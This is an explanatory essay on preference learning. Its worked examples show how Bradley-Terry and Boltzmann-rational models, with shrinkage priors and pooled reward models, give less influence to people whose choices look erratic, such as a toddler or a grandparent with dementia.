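# How preference-learning models treat people whose choices look erratic

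## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

Preference learning methods use people's choices to estimate what they want. Developers use these methods in chatbots, recommender systems and robots, largely because most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to write down everything they care about. People sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, so each method needs an assumption about how often this happens. The usual assumption has the side effect that people whose choices look erratic can have less influence than others when a system combines several people's preferences.

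Suppose a household robot plans the meals and evenings of a parent, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The parent picks the same dinner nearly every time. The toddler points at the pasta on Monday and pushes it away on Tuesday, and the grandparent wants the window open and a minute later wants it shut. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), uses a similar family, with a second parent and a teenager, as its first example. It raises the problem of whose preferences the machine should follow, since it can't always please everyone. One commenter wondered whether to weight everybody's values equally, including young children's, or to trust better-informed people more. The robot's designers could settle this with an explicit rule, or they could settle it without noticing, through the statistical method they use to estimate what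 people want from their choices.

Ana and Ben share a choice between two options, x and y. Utility is a number for how good an option is for a person, and only differences in utility matter in what follows. Ana's utility is 1 higher for x than for y, while Ben's is 1 higher for y than for x. Their preferences are equally strong, but they differ in how reliably they pick what they prefer. The rationality parameter, β, measures this reliability, and it is 4 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben.

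### The choice formula

The standard assumption about error is the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. Under this model the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). With only two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of x − utility of y)))

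When β is 0, every choice is a coin flip, and as β grows, the person's error rate approaches zero. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−4)) for Ana, so she picks x 98.2 percent of the time, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) for Ben, so he picks y 62.2 percent of the time. Over a hundred such decisions, Ana would pick the option she likes less about 2 times, and Ben would do so about 38 times.

Mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If y were better for Ben by 6 instead of 1, he would choose it 95.3 percent of the time with the same β. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the model for this reason but acknowledges that it misses other features of human decisions. Some authors write the formula with a temperature, τ, equal to 1/β, so a high temperature means erratic choices.

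### Where the model comes from

The formula is much older than its use in AI. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to it through food tasting, where tasters tire quickly and judge best with only a few samples in front of them.

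The 1952 paper includes a case of people who disagree, which Bradley (1982) retells in *Paired Comparisons*. Two judges each compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the pork from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, the other in 7 of 10. The statistical test showed that the judges had preferences and that these conflicted. The conflict was hidden when Bradley and Terry combined the two records, because the three diets had then won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons out of 20 each, which looks like near indifference.

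The Boltzmann-rational formula follows from a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a person's choices obey it, we can assign each option a positive number so that the person chooses the option with a probability equal to its share of the total. Writing that number as exp(β × utility) gives the Boltzmann-rational model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula by assuming that an observer knows only that a person does well enough on average, falling short of the best by some tolerable amount. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing further about the person, and a smaller shortfall means a higher β. Both arguments support the shape of the formula, but neither determines which β to use for a particular kind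 of person, such as a toddler.

AI researchers first met the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind observed behaviour. Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the early algorithms implicitly assumed that the person observed made no errors. Ramachandran and Amir dropped that assumption in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They used a Boltzmann-type formula with a parameter, equivalent to β, for confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

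Ten years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and marked the better clip. The team used these answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that estimates how highly people would rate what an AI system does, and trained the system to score well on it. Their formula was Bradley-Terry without β, which is equivalent to a β of 1 for every contractor. They added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some errors even when one clip is far better.

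The methods used to train today's language models grew out of that work. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard training pipeline, in which the Bradley-Terry formula treats annotators (the people who compare the outputs) as if they all chose in the same way. They also give a version with a separate β for each annotator, which several research groups use. (In direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, β instead sets how strongly training holds the language model near its starting point.) Experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) showed that setting β too high, and so trusting people's choices too much, is especially harmful to the estimates. Yet according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual practice is to fix one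 β for all the feedback.

### Caring and consistency enter as one number

In the Bradley-Terry formula, β and the utility difference appear only as a product. Ana's β is 4 and her utility difference is 1, so she picks x 98.2 percent of the time. If her β were 8 and her utility difference 0.5, the product would still be 4 and she would pick x just as often. An observer couldn't tell these two cases apart from any number of such choices.

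Ben's product is 0.5 × 1, which equals 4 × 0.125. His record would therefore be exactly the same whether he cares as much as Ana but often makes mistakes, or is as reliable as Ana but cares one eighth as much.

Economists who model consumer choice have long worked with this limit. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, derive it from the fact that utility has no units, so doubling a person's utilities in the model has the same effect on predicted choices as halving the random part. Economists call differences in how random people's choices are "scale heterogeneity", and Hess and Train argue that researchers who claim to have measured it separately from other differences between people are mistaken. Unlike most AI researchers, they attribute the apparent randomness to factors that the researcher left out of the model. On this account, Ben may be making no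 mistakes and may instead be responding to something the robot does not record.

The same result appears in recent work on AI. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that rewards and rationality cannot both be recovered from behaviour when both are unknown, and that a wrong value for rationality distorts the scale of the rewards. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), each person has their own β, and the procedure estimates β times that person's true parameter. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in each person's utility function to sum to 1, which allows sufficiently varied choices to determine the temperature. But this convention assumes how much each person cares in total rather than inferring it from evidence. Some assumption is necessary unless there is information beyond the choices themselves.

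### From one person's choices to a combined score

A learning system starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to a person's possible utilities before it has seen any choices, and revises it into a posterior as it sees them. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Ana prefers x by 1 or y by 1, does the same for Ben, and has the correct β for each of them. After Ana picks x once, the posterior probability that she prefers x is 98.2 percent. After Ben picks y once, the posterior probability that he prefers y is only 62.2 percent. The robot learned far more from Ana's choice than from Ben's. To act on a posterior, a system normally uses its mean, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the mean minimizes the expected loss.

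For several people, the simplest rule is to add up everyone's estimated utilities for each option and pick the option with the highest combined score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which rejects this rule, lists the satisfaction of people's aggregate preferences among the four assumptions behind the dominant practice in AI alignment. Much of that practice uses a pooled model instead of estimating each person's utilities separately. A pooled model is one reward model fitted to many people's choices as if one person had made them all. *PEBS* (2026) objects that such a model fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual individual.

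A person's influence is how much the options' combined scores would change if that person's true preference were reversed. With the true utilities, Ana contributes +1 to x's score minus y's and Ben contributes −1, so the difference is 0, a tie. The difference would rise to 2 if Ben came to prefer x by 1, or fall to −2 if Ana came to prefer y by 1. Either reversal changes it by 2, so Ana and Ben have equal influence.

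Suppose the robot now estimates each person's preferences separately from a very long record of choices, assuming that everybody's β is 1. It interprets Ana's product of 4 as a utility difference of 4 and Ben's product of 0.5 as a difference of 0.5. The total is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 in favour of x, although the options are actually tied. Reversing Ben's preference would change the total by 1, while reversing Ana's would change it by 8. She has eight times his influence, which is the ratio of their β values, even though they care equally. Observing more choices would not reduce this difference.

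### What it means to count for less

Ben had less influence on this calculation, which is different from having lower moral weight, though "counts for less" could describe either. A person has lower moral weight if the people who design or run the system treat that person's good as less important, for example by halving Ben's utilities before adding them. Nobody did that to Ben, whose estimate entered the sum once, at full weight, just as Ana's did.

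Less accurate service is a separate problem, which can arise even when the robot serves only one person. If the robot looks after Ben alone and goes by a single choice, it will give him the wrong option 38 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Ana. After a thousand choices, there is hardly any doubt that Ben prefers y, so a robot serving only him would serve him well. But in the shared decision, under the assumption that everyone's β is 1, his influence would still be an eighth of Ana's.

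The question is whether systems that learn from choices in this way give erratic choosers less influence, whether that is a fault, and what designers should do about it. The answer depends partly on ethics and partly on whether toddlers and people with dementia do choose less consistently, as the household example assumes, whether anyone can tell error apart from weak preference, and whether systems discount erratic choosers outside worked examples.

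There are five main views on how to treat people whose choices look erratic. The first is that less reliable answers should count for less because they are weaker evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), for example, includes a proposal to score annotators for consistency and give low scorers less weight in training. The second is that inconsistent choice is itself a sign that a person cares little or has no settled preference, so that person should have little influence. The third is that each person's utilities should be rescaled to a common range or spread before being added up. The fourth is that utilities should not be added at all, and each person should instead get an equal vote or an equal bargaining position. The fifth is that designers should draw on evidence other than choices. Some who hold this view, including Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, doubt that preferences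 are the right target at all.

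## How doubt about one person's preferences reduces that person's influence

Ana's eightfold influence came from the robot's wrong assumption that everyone's β is 1. If its designers give it the correct values, 4 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, it no longer treats Ben's errors as a lack of interest. Ben still has less influence, at least for a while. The robot is less certain about what he wants, so its estimate of his preference stays close to where it started.

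### How much one answer reveals

Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about an unknown number by its Fisher information. This is high when a small change in the number would noticeably change the probability of the answer. Here the unknown number is a person's utility difference, d, and p is the probability that the person picks the better option, 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). If d rises slightly, the logarithm of the probability of picking the better option rises at the rate β(1 − p), and the logarithm of the probability of picking the worse one falls at the rate βp. Squaring these rates and averaging them over the two possible answers gives

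information in one answer = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses a general version of this formula, in which utility depends on many features, to decide which annotator should compare which pair of outputs.

When a person is close to indifferent, p is close to one half and the information from one answer is about β²/4, which is 4 for Ana and 0.0625 for Ben. Ana's β is eight times Ben's, and the information depends on the square of β, so one of her answers gives as much information as 64 of his.

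### Shrinkage toward indifference

Suppose the robot starts with a bell-shaped (normal) prior for each person's utility difference, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It treats a preference for x as just as likely as a preference for y, and it expects most differences to be smaller than 2. The posterior mean is then roughly a weighted average of the prior mean and the difference that the answers suggest. The prior gets a weight of 1 (one divided by its variance), and n answers get a weight of nβ²/4, their total information. Since the prior mean is 0,

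posterior mean ≈ true difference × (nβ²/4) / (1 + nβ²/4)

After five answers from each person, this fraction is 20/21, or 0.95, for Ana and 0.3125/1.3125, or 0.24, for Ben. Statisticians call the pull toward the prior "shrinkage", and here it makes Ben look nearly indifferent. He would need 320 answers, 64 times as many as Ana, to reach 0.95.

| Answers from each person | Estimate of Ana's preference for x | Estimate of Ben's preference for y | Ana's influence divided by Ben's |
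|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 320 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The ratio of 64 holds only when Ana and Ben are nearly indifferent between the options. At a true difference of 1, Ana almost always picks x, and her information per answer drops from 4 to 0.28. Ben's hardly changes, at 0.059, so the ratio falls to about 5. In their survey of preference learning, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons with a nearly certain outcome contribute little information. If Ana picks x every time, the robot learns that she prefers x but not whether she prefers it by 1 or by 3. Above a difference of about 1.4, Ben's answers contain more information about the size of his preference than Ana's do about hers, because the frequency of his mistakes depends on that size.

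This helps Ben little when he has given few answers. With the same prior and a true difference of 1, the exact posterior mean after five answers, averaged over the answers each person might give, is about 1.02 for Ana and 0.24 for Ben, so the approximation was close. Five choices of x from Ana rule out nearly every possibility in which she prefers y, and the remaining possibilities average about 1. Even if Ben chooses y all five times, there are still many possibilities in which he prefers x and many in which he prefers y.

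*The Missing Coefficients* describes a current system with this kind of prior. The system blends several copies of a language model, each trained to do well on a different quality measure, in proportions that it infers from a person's choices. Its prior gives every measure the same expected weight, so someone who has given no feedback gets an equal blend. In simulations that matched the system's assumptions, the paper found that uncertainty about a person's preferences narrowed little after 10 or even 25 comparisons.

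The same experiments suggest that shrinkage can make a system's output less appealing to users. Language models simulated users who judged summaries of radiology reports. After 100 choices per user, the simulated users preferred the system's output to that of a version without a prior in only 28 percent of the comparisons that had a clear winner. After 500 choices, the figure was 44 percent. However, the blends from the version without a prior varied more depending on which choices it was given.

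### What happens when the robot adds up the estimates

Ana's and Ben's true utilities cancel out, but after five answers from each, the combined score favours x by about 0.95 − 0.24 = 0.71. Reversing Ana's true preference would change the score by about 1.9, and reversing Ben's would change it by about 0.48, so Ana has four times Ben's influence. If Ben cared twice as much as Ana, y would be the better choice for the pair. But his estimated preference for y would be only about 0.48, compared with Ana's 0.95 for x, so the robot would normally choose x.

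In most cases the robot would choose x whatever Ben answered. There is a 91 percent chance that Ana picks x all five times. The exact calculation then puts her estimate at 1.08, and Ben's at only 0.97 even if he picks y all five times.

In the extreme case, a person's β is 0 and the posterior is the same as the prior. Suppose the grandparent chooses between soup, pasta and fish entirely at random, and the prior gives all three dinners the same expected utility, say 0.5. The robot then adds 0.5 to the score of each dinner, which leaves their order unchanged. The rest of the family therefore decides what everyone eats, even if the grandparent cares about dinner more than anyone else at the table.

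Research on whom to ask for feedback can make erratic choosers seem better off than this. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated a restaurant recommender that could put each question to any of 21 people, with β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. Choosing the person whose answer would be most informative at each step worked better than always choosing the most consistent person, the one with the highest β. The most informative β was high at first, when the recommender still had to learn which features people liked, and fell once it needed to learn how much they liked them. For the same reason, a recommender of research papers in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) sometimes learns more from a professor with a β of 0.01 than from one with a β of 50.

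Both studies assume that people have the same utilities and differ only in reliability, so the recommender can learn the direction of a preference from one person and then ask a different, erratic person about its size. But Ben's preferences are separate from Ana's, so the robot cannot learn from her answers whether he prefers x or y.

### Shrinkage toward the majority

So far the robot has started from indifference. Designers who have data on other people often use the population average as the prior instead, because it is a better first guess for most new users. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on learning preferences from few choices, suggests estimating the prior from population data when it is available.

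With this prior, the robot starts by assuming that Ben wants what most people want. Suppose that people prefer x by 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and that Ben still prefers y by 1. After five answers, his choices have a weight of 0.24 and the population average has a weight of 0.76, so the robot estimates that he prefers x by 0.52. He appears to support Ana instead of weakly opposing her. The robot would need about 16 answers to bring this estimate to zero, and more to conclude that he prefers y.

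Under either prior, reversing Ben's own preference changes the combined score by about 0.48 after five answers. The population prior also adds a contribution in the majority's direction that doesn't depend on him. This would help Ben if he had ordinary tastes, because the robot would start with the right answer, but it hurts erratic choosers whose tastes are unusual. For someone with a β of 0, the estimate stays at the population average permanently, so including them in the sum adds weight to whatever most people prefer.

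*Undertone* (2026), a method for predicting how much a person will like an image, uses a prior of this kind. Its estimate starts from the average of other raters (219 of them on one benchmark) and comes to reflect mainly the person's own tastes as their ratings accumulate. The first few ratings move the estimate mostly in directions in which earlier raters differed from one another. This lets *Undertone* work with few ratings, but a person whose taste is unusual in a way that no earlier rater's was would have to supply far more evidence.

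A population prior helps more when a newcomer closely resembles the people before them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested this with students simulated by a language model, who each compared two tutoring answers on 24 questions. A score of 0 meant showing answers in random styles, and 100 meant the best possible selection. For students with eight new profiles, two methods that start from the average of earlier students both scored 23, while learning about each student from scratch scored 30. The researchers suggest that the average fitted these students poorly. In two more varied groups, one of these methods scored 37 and 38, while learning from scratch scored 27 and 28.

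Puech and colleagues got better results, between 44 and 48, with a prior that also describes how students differ from the average. Their system uses this prior only while it has predicted earlier students' choices better than learning from scratch would have. In a separate simulation with users who had nothing in common, removing this check raised the system's losses to 13 percent above those from learning about each user alone. Because their model gives every student the same β, the experiment shows how a population prior can mislead but not whether it misleads more about erratic students.

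### Shrinkage of individual raters in PEBS

*PEBS* applies shrinkage to people who rate language model outputs. A shared reward model scores each response, and PEBS then estimates two numbers for every rater: a slope, which is how many rating points the person adds for each extra point of reward, and an offset, which is how generous the person's ratings are overall. PEBS pulls both toward the population mean. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the error variance of the individual estimate. This is the same rule as for Ana and Ben, and it gives the fraction in the formula above when τ² is 1 and V is 4/(nβ²).

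The main test used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated responses from 0 to 100. It covered 1,394 raters with between 6 and 144 ratings each. With a single slope and offset for everybody, the typical prediction error was 25.52 points. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58 percent below the first figure. *PEBS* reports that shrinkage made predictions more accurate for 71.9 percent of raters and less accurate for the other 28.1 percent.

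The method pulls raters with few ratings hardest toward the mean. If many of them come from underrepresented groups, those groups lose more of what makes their ratings distinctive. PEBS recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than treating everyone alike, but it started to do better at five.

PEBS is only a partial example of what happens to Ben. It uses one figure for the random variation in everyone's ratings, so it does not pull an erratic rater harder than a consistent one who rated just as many responses of similar variety. It also leaves the order of the responses to the shared reward model. In the test, the adjusted scores picked the response that the rater preferred in 68.34 percent of pairs, exactly as often as before the adjustment. Nor does most of the gain in accuracy have any bearing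 on influence. Shrinking the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46 percent, and shrinking the slope alone reduced it by 0.74 percent. The offset raises or lowers all of a person's scores equally, so it cannot change which response wins when a system adds up several people's scores. The slope can, because a person with a steep slope creates larger gaps between the options. (Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common spread, the third of the five views, would remove such differences.)

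### When more answers are enough

If the robot knows each person's β, more data eventually solve the problem. Barnett and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the truth for any positive, finite β, provided that the prior does not rule the truth out. Each answer adds, on average, some evidence against every wrong hypothesis. As this evidence accumulates, the prior stops mattering, and Ana and Ben come to have equal influence.

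A person has to give 80/β² answers near indifference before the answers have 20 times the weight of the prior, as Ana's do after five. That is 320 answers for Ben, 8,000 for someone with a β of 0.1 and 32,000 for someone with a β of 0.05. If the designers had given the prior a variance of 4 instead of 1, assuming that people's preferences vary more, Ben's estimate after five answers would be about 0.56 instead of 0.24. A designer who underestimates how much people differ will therefore shrink Ben's estimate too far.

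Systems rarely have hundreds of answers from one person to the same question. At one dinner a day, the robot would need more than ten months to see 320 choices, and a toddler's tastes may well change in that time. Systems can save time by combining answers to related questions, but the experiments above still had little data on each person. The simulated students made 24 choices each, which would bring Ben's estimate to about 0.6. If the ratings in PRISM were choices between x and y, and everyone had Ben's β, the estimate would be 0.27 for the person with the fewest ratings and 0.90 for the person with the most.

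A person with a β of 0 chooses completely at random, so no amount of data on their choices reveals their preferences. The robot's estimate for that person remains whatever prior its designers chose, which could be indifference or the taste of the majority. Freedman and colleagues derive limits on how many questions a system must ask, which depend on β multiplied by the utility difference. Because random choices provide no information, they have to assume that at least one person's β is above 0.

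## How one model fitted to everyone favours consistent choosers

So far the robot has kept separate estimates for Ana and Ben, with the correct β for each. Developers more often fit one pooled model with the same β for everyone. As *PEBS* points out, the standard training objective leaves out who gave which answer. Ben loses influence here too, but for a different reason, and collecting more answers from everyone does not restore his influence.

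### The fitted score follows the average win rate

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same question many times, equally often, and the robot fits one score difference, s, in favour of x. With β set to 1, the model gives every answer the same probability of being x, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If k of the n answers are x, the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset is

k × log(p) + (n − k) × log(1 − p)

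The best s makes this as large as possible. Its slope with respect to s is k − np, which is zero when p = k/n. The fitted model therefore reproduces the share of answers that favoured x. Writing w for that share,

s = log(w / (1 − w))

As answers accumulate, w approaches the average of the individual probabilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines the pooled win probability of a chatbot's response as this average. Ana picks x 98.2 percent of the time and Ben picks it 37.8 percent of the time, so w is 0.680 and s is 0.75 in favour of x, although the options are tied.

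With more than two options, the fitted model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. If developers draw both options in each pair at random in the same way, the model's scores then rank the options by the share of comparisons each one wins, known in voting theory as the Borda score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

The hidden weighting appears when differences are small. Near zero, the Bradley-Terry curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so a person with utility difference d picks x with probability of about 1/2 + βd/4. Averaging this over N people and solving for s gives

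s ≈ (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_N d_N) / N

This is an average of people's utility differences, weighted by each person's β. The developers did not choose these weights, and the formula they fitted contains none.

### One Ana against several Bens

At a utility difference of 1, the straight line is no longer accurate, but Ana still has more influence than Ben. If each gives a hundred answers, Ben's mistakes cancel some of his votes for y and leave a net 24, while Ana's leave a net 96 for x. More exactly, Ana's win rate for x is 0.482 above one half and Ben's is 0.122 below it, so she moves the average about 3.9 times as far as he does.

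If more people like Ben join the household, each with a β of 0.5 and a preference of 1 for y, the robot is slow to change its choice:

| People like Ben, against one Ana | Total utility favours | Average win rate of x | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 68.0% | x |
| 2 | y by 1 | 57.9% | x |
| 3 | y by 2 | 52.9% | x |
| 4 | y by 3 | 49.8% | y |

Ana had 8 times Ben's influence when the robot converted each person's long record into a utility difference before adding. With a pooled model, the robot averages their win rates first, and a win rate cannot exceed 1. Ana can therefore move the average by at most 0.5, and she already moves it by 0.482. If she cared three times as much, her influence would grow by only 4 percent, whereas if Ben cared three times as much, his would grow to 2.6 times its current size. If the utility difference were 6 for both of them, Ana would have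 only 1.1 times Ben's influence, but if it were 0.1, she would have 7.9 times his. The favouritism is therefore worst on questions that matter little to each person.

Because the curve flattens, the model also undercounts strong preferences, even among equally consistent people. Suppose Ana faces five others who share her β of 4 and prefer y by only 0.1 each. Total utility favours x by 0.5, but each of the five moves the average by 0.099, or 0.493 together, and they narrowly outvote her. Gölz and colleagues, who assume the same β for everyone, use populations like this to prove that pooled training can lose average utility.

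Differences in β as large as Ana and Ben's are plausible. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenter set the angles, the true differences were known, and the steepness of each person's curve could only reflect how reliably they responded to those differences. Steepness ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a difference of one step, the most consistent participant would move a pooled average about four times as far as the least consistent one. These judgements had a correct answer, though, so the range for preferences could be wider or narrower.

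### More answers do not correct the error

When the robot knows each person's β, x's false lead falls from 0.71 after five answers per person to 0.05 after 320. In the pooled model, the lead settles at 0.75, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) falls from 0.16 after 50 answers per person to 0.016 after 5,000. More data only make the wrong figure more precise, because the model treats a difference in β as a difference in utility.

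Ben can gain influence by answering more often than Ana, since every answer in the pool counts as a vote. He would have to give about 3.9 answers for each of hers to bring the score back to a tie. An erratic person who stops answering early loses influence both because their choices are inconsistent and because they give fewer answers.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, propose identifying users and asking each of them the same question repeatedly as a remedy for the flattening. One answer from each of many users reveals the average win probability, which can favour one option while average utility favours the other. With repeated answers, a system can estimate each user's utility difference and average those estimates instead. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm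 of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must get right. But existing datasets have few repetitions. In an early release from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

Their proof assumes that β is known and the same for everyone. When β differs, the remedy makes Ben's position worse, because it removes the flattening that had offset part of the difference. If the robot applied one of their estimators to Ana and Ben with β set to 1 for both, her influence would be 3.9 times his after one answer each and 4.5 times after five, and would approach 8 times as they gave more answers.

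### When a single score can describe a mixed group

Designers might hope that a poor fit to the data would alert them to the problem with the pooled model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if each option can be given a positive number so that, for every pair, the odds that one option beats the other equal the ratio of their numbers. In terms of log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of win rate to loss rate), the log odds of x over y plus those of y over z must equal those of x over z.

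The condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses arise independently, for example when one source supplies good responses and another supplies bad ones. Conversely, any win rates that meet the condition could have come from such a process. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition may fail if developers produce the better response by editing the worse one.

As data accumulate, the fitted model approaches the true win rates if the condition holds, and otherwise only the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to them. In a test on 16 artificial items, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted win rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the condition held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not.

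The theorem covers comparison data from any source, so it also applies to data pooled from people with different β values. Their pooled choices generally fail the condition, even if they all want the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben both value x at 2, y at 1 and z at 0, but have different β values. Together they choose x over y 80.2 percent of the time, and y over z equally often, which gives log odds of 1.40 for each pair. A single score for each option would require log odds of 2.80 for x over z, or a win rate of 94.3 percent, but the actual rate is 86.5 percent.

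Disagreement can cause a worse failure, in which no ranking agrees with every majority. Dong and colleagues give an example where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. They also show that more of these conflicts arise when a reward model can distinguish more responses, which is one reason a more detailed model can fit a mixed group less well.

Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models and found that 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds was inconsistent with any single score per model. In simulations where a single score was correct, chance alone produced an average of 2.5 percent. The inconsistency reduced predictive accuracy very little, and Xing notes that it could come from combining different voters and questions.

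However, a good fit is not evidence that people have equal influence. With only two options, one score can reproduce any win rate, including the one that gave x its false lead. When everyone is close to indifferent, the log odds add up almost perfectly, but this is also when influence follows β most closely. Pukdee and colleagues' condition is about whether a score can reproduce the average win rates, which already contain the hidden weighting.

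A further distortion arises if different people judge different pairs. In an example from Xing, the options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone, and β is 0.4 for comparisons of A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. A then wins 60 percent of the time against each of the others, while B beats C 88 percent of the time. Over all its comparisons, B wins 64 percent and A wins 60 percent, so the pooled model ranks B first, even though everyone prefers A and A wins a majority against both rivals. Xing's example is about questions that need different amounts of attention, but the same thing would happen if the most consistent people had judged only B and C.

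### Separate β values with shared utilities

If the dataset records who gave each answer, designers can fit a β for each person. In Liu and colleagues' version, everyone still shares one score difference, s. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates each person's β from information about that person.

A model with separate β values works well if people share the same utilities. When Ana and Ben both value x, y and z at 2, 1 and 0, it fits both of their records exactly. Ben's answers still have less effect on the estimate, but this doesn't disadvantage him, because Ana's answers are also evidence about what he wants.

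If Ana and Ben disagree, separate β values can hurt Ben more than pooling did. The model has to give s one sign for both of them. If s is positive, Ana's record fits perfectly, but no positive β fits Ben, who picks y 62 percent of the time. His best available β is 0, which treats his answers as random. If s is negative, Ben's record fits and Ana's answers are treated as random instead. The fitting procedure picks the sign that makes the data more probable. Treating Ana as random lowers the average log probability of her answers by 0.603, while treating Ben as random lowers his by only 0.030. The model therefore favours x, and Ben has no influence on the result.

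Nineteen people like Ben would not outweigh Ana, since 19 × 0.0303 is 0.576. It would take 20 to make the model favour y, compared with four in the pooled model.

A consistent chooser can also get an estimated β of 0. This would happen to someone who has a β of 4 and prefers y in a large group that mostly prefers x. In this model, β measures how well a person's answers agree with the shared utilities, so a consistent dissenter looks the same as someone who chooses at random. Allowing negative values of β would be worse, because Ben's estimate would be minus one eighth of Ana's and the model would count his choices of y as evidence for x.

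Estimating β from personal information can apply the discount to people who have not yet answered anything. Liu and colleagues mention demographic characteristics and background as possible inputs. If age were one of them, and older people in the dataset had often disagreed with the shared utilities, a new older user would start with a low β, however consistent their own choices turned out to be.

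## First view: less reliable answers should count for less

The first view is strongest when Ana and Ben want the same things. A system can then give Ben's answers less weight without harming him, because Ana's answers also help it learn what he wants. Another version of the view covers people who want different things, but it rests on a different argument and leads to different weights.

### Judging a shared fact

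Suppose the robot needs to know which of two cartons of milk is fresher. It has no sense of smell, so it asks Ana and Ben. We set the difference in freshness to 1 and use it in place of the utility difference. With the same β values as before, Ana is right 98.2 percent of the time and Ben 62.2 percent.

Before it asks, the robot thinks either carton equally likely to be the fresher one. Write p for the probability that a person is right, and assume that one person's mistakes don't depend on another's. Each answer in favour of a carton multiplies the odds that it is fresher by p/(1 − p), and each answer against it divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the robot should give each answer

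weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and choose the carton with the larger total. Whatever people answer, this is the carton more likely to be fresher, so no other rule is right more often. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, cite a 1979 proof by Shapley as well as theirs, and go on to cases where people's mistakes are related.

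In the Bradley-Terry model, p/(1 − p) equals exp(β × difference), so the weight is β × difference. Ana's answer has a weight of 4 and Ben's has 0.5, so one answer from Ana balances eight from people like Ben. The ratio is the same for any difference. If the cartons differed by only 0.1, Ana would be right 59.9 percent of the time and Ben 51.2 percent, and it would still take eight answers like Ben's to balance one like Ana's. People like Ben seldom all agree, though. With a difference of 1, the robot would have to ask about 33 of them, on average, before the right carton led by eight answers.

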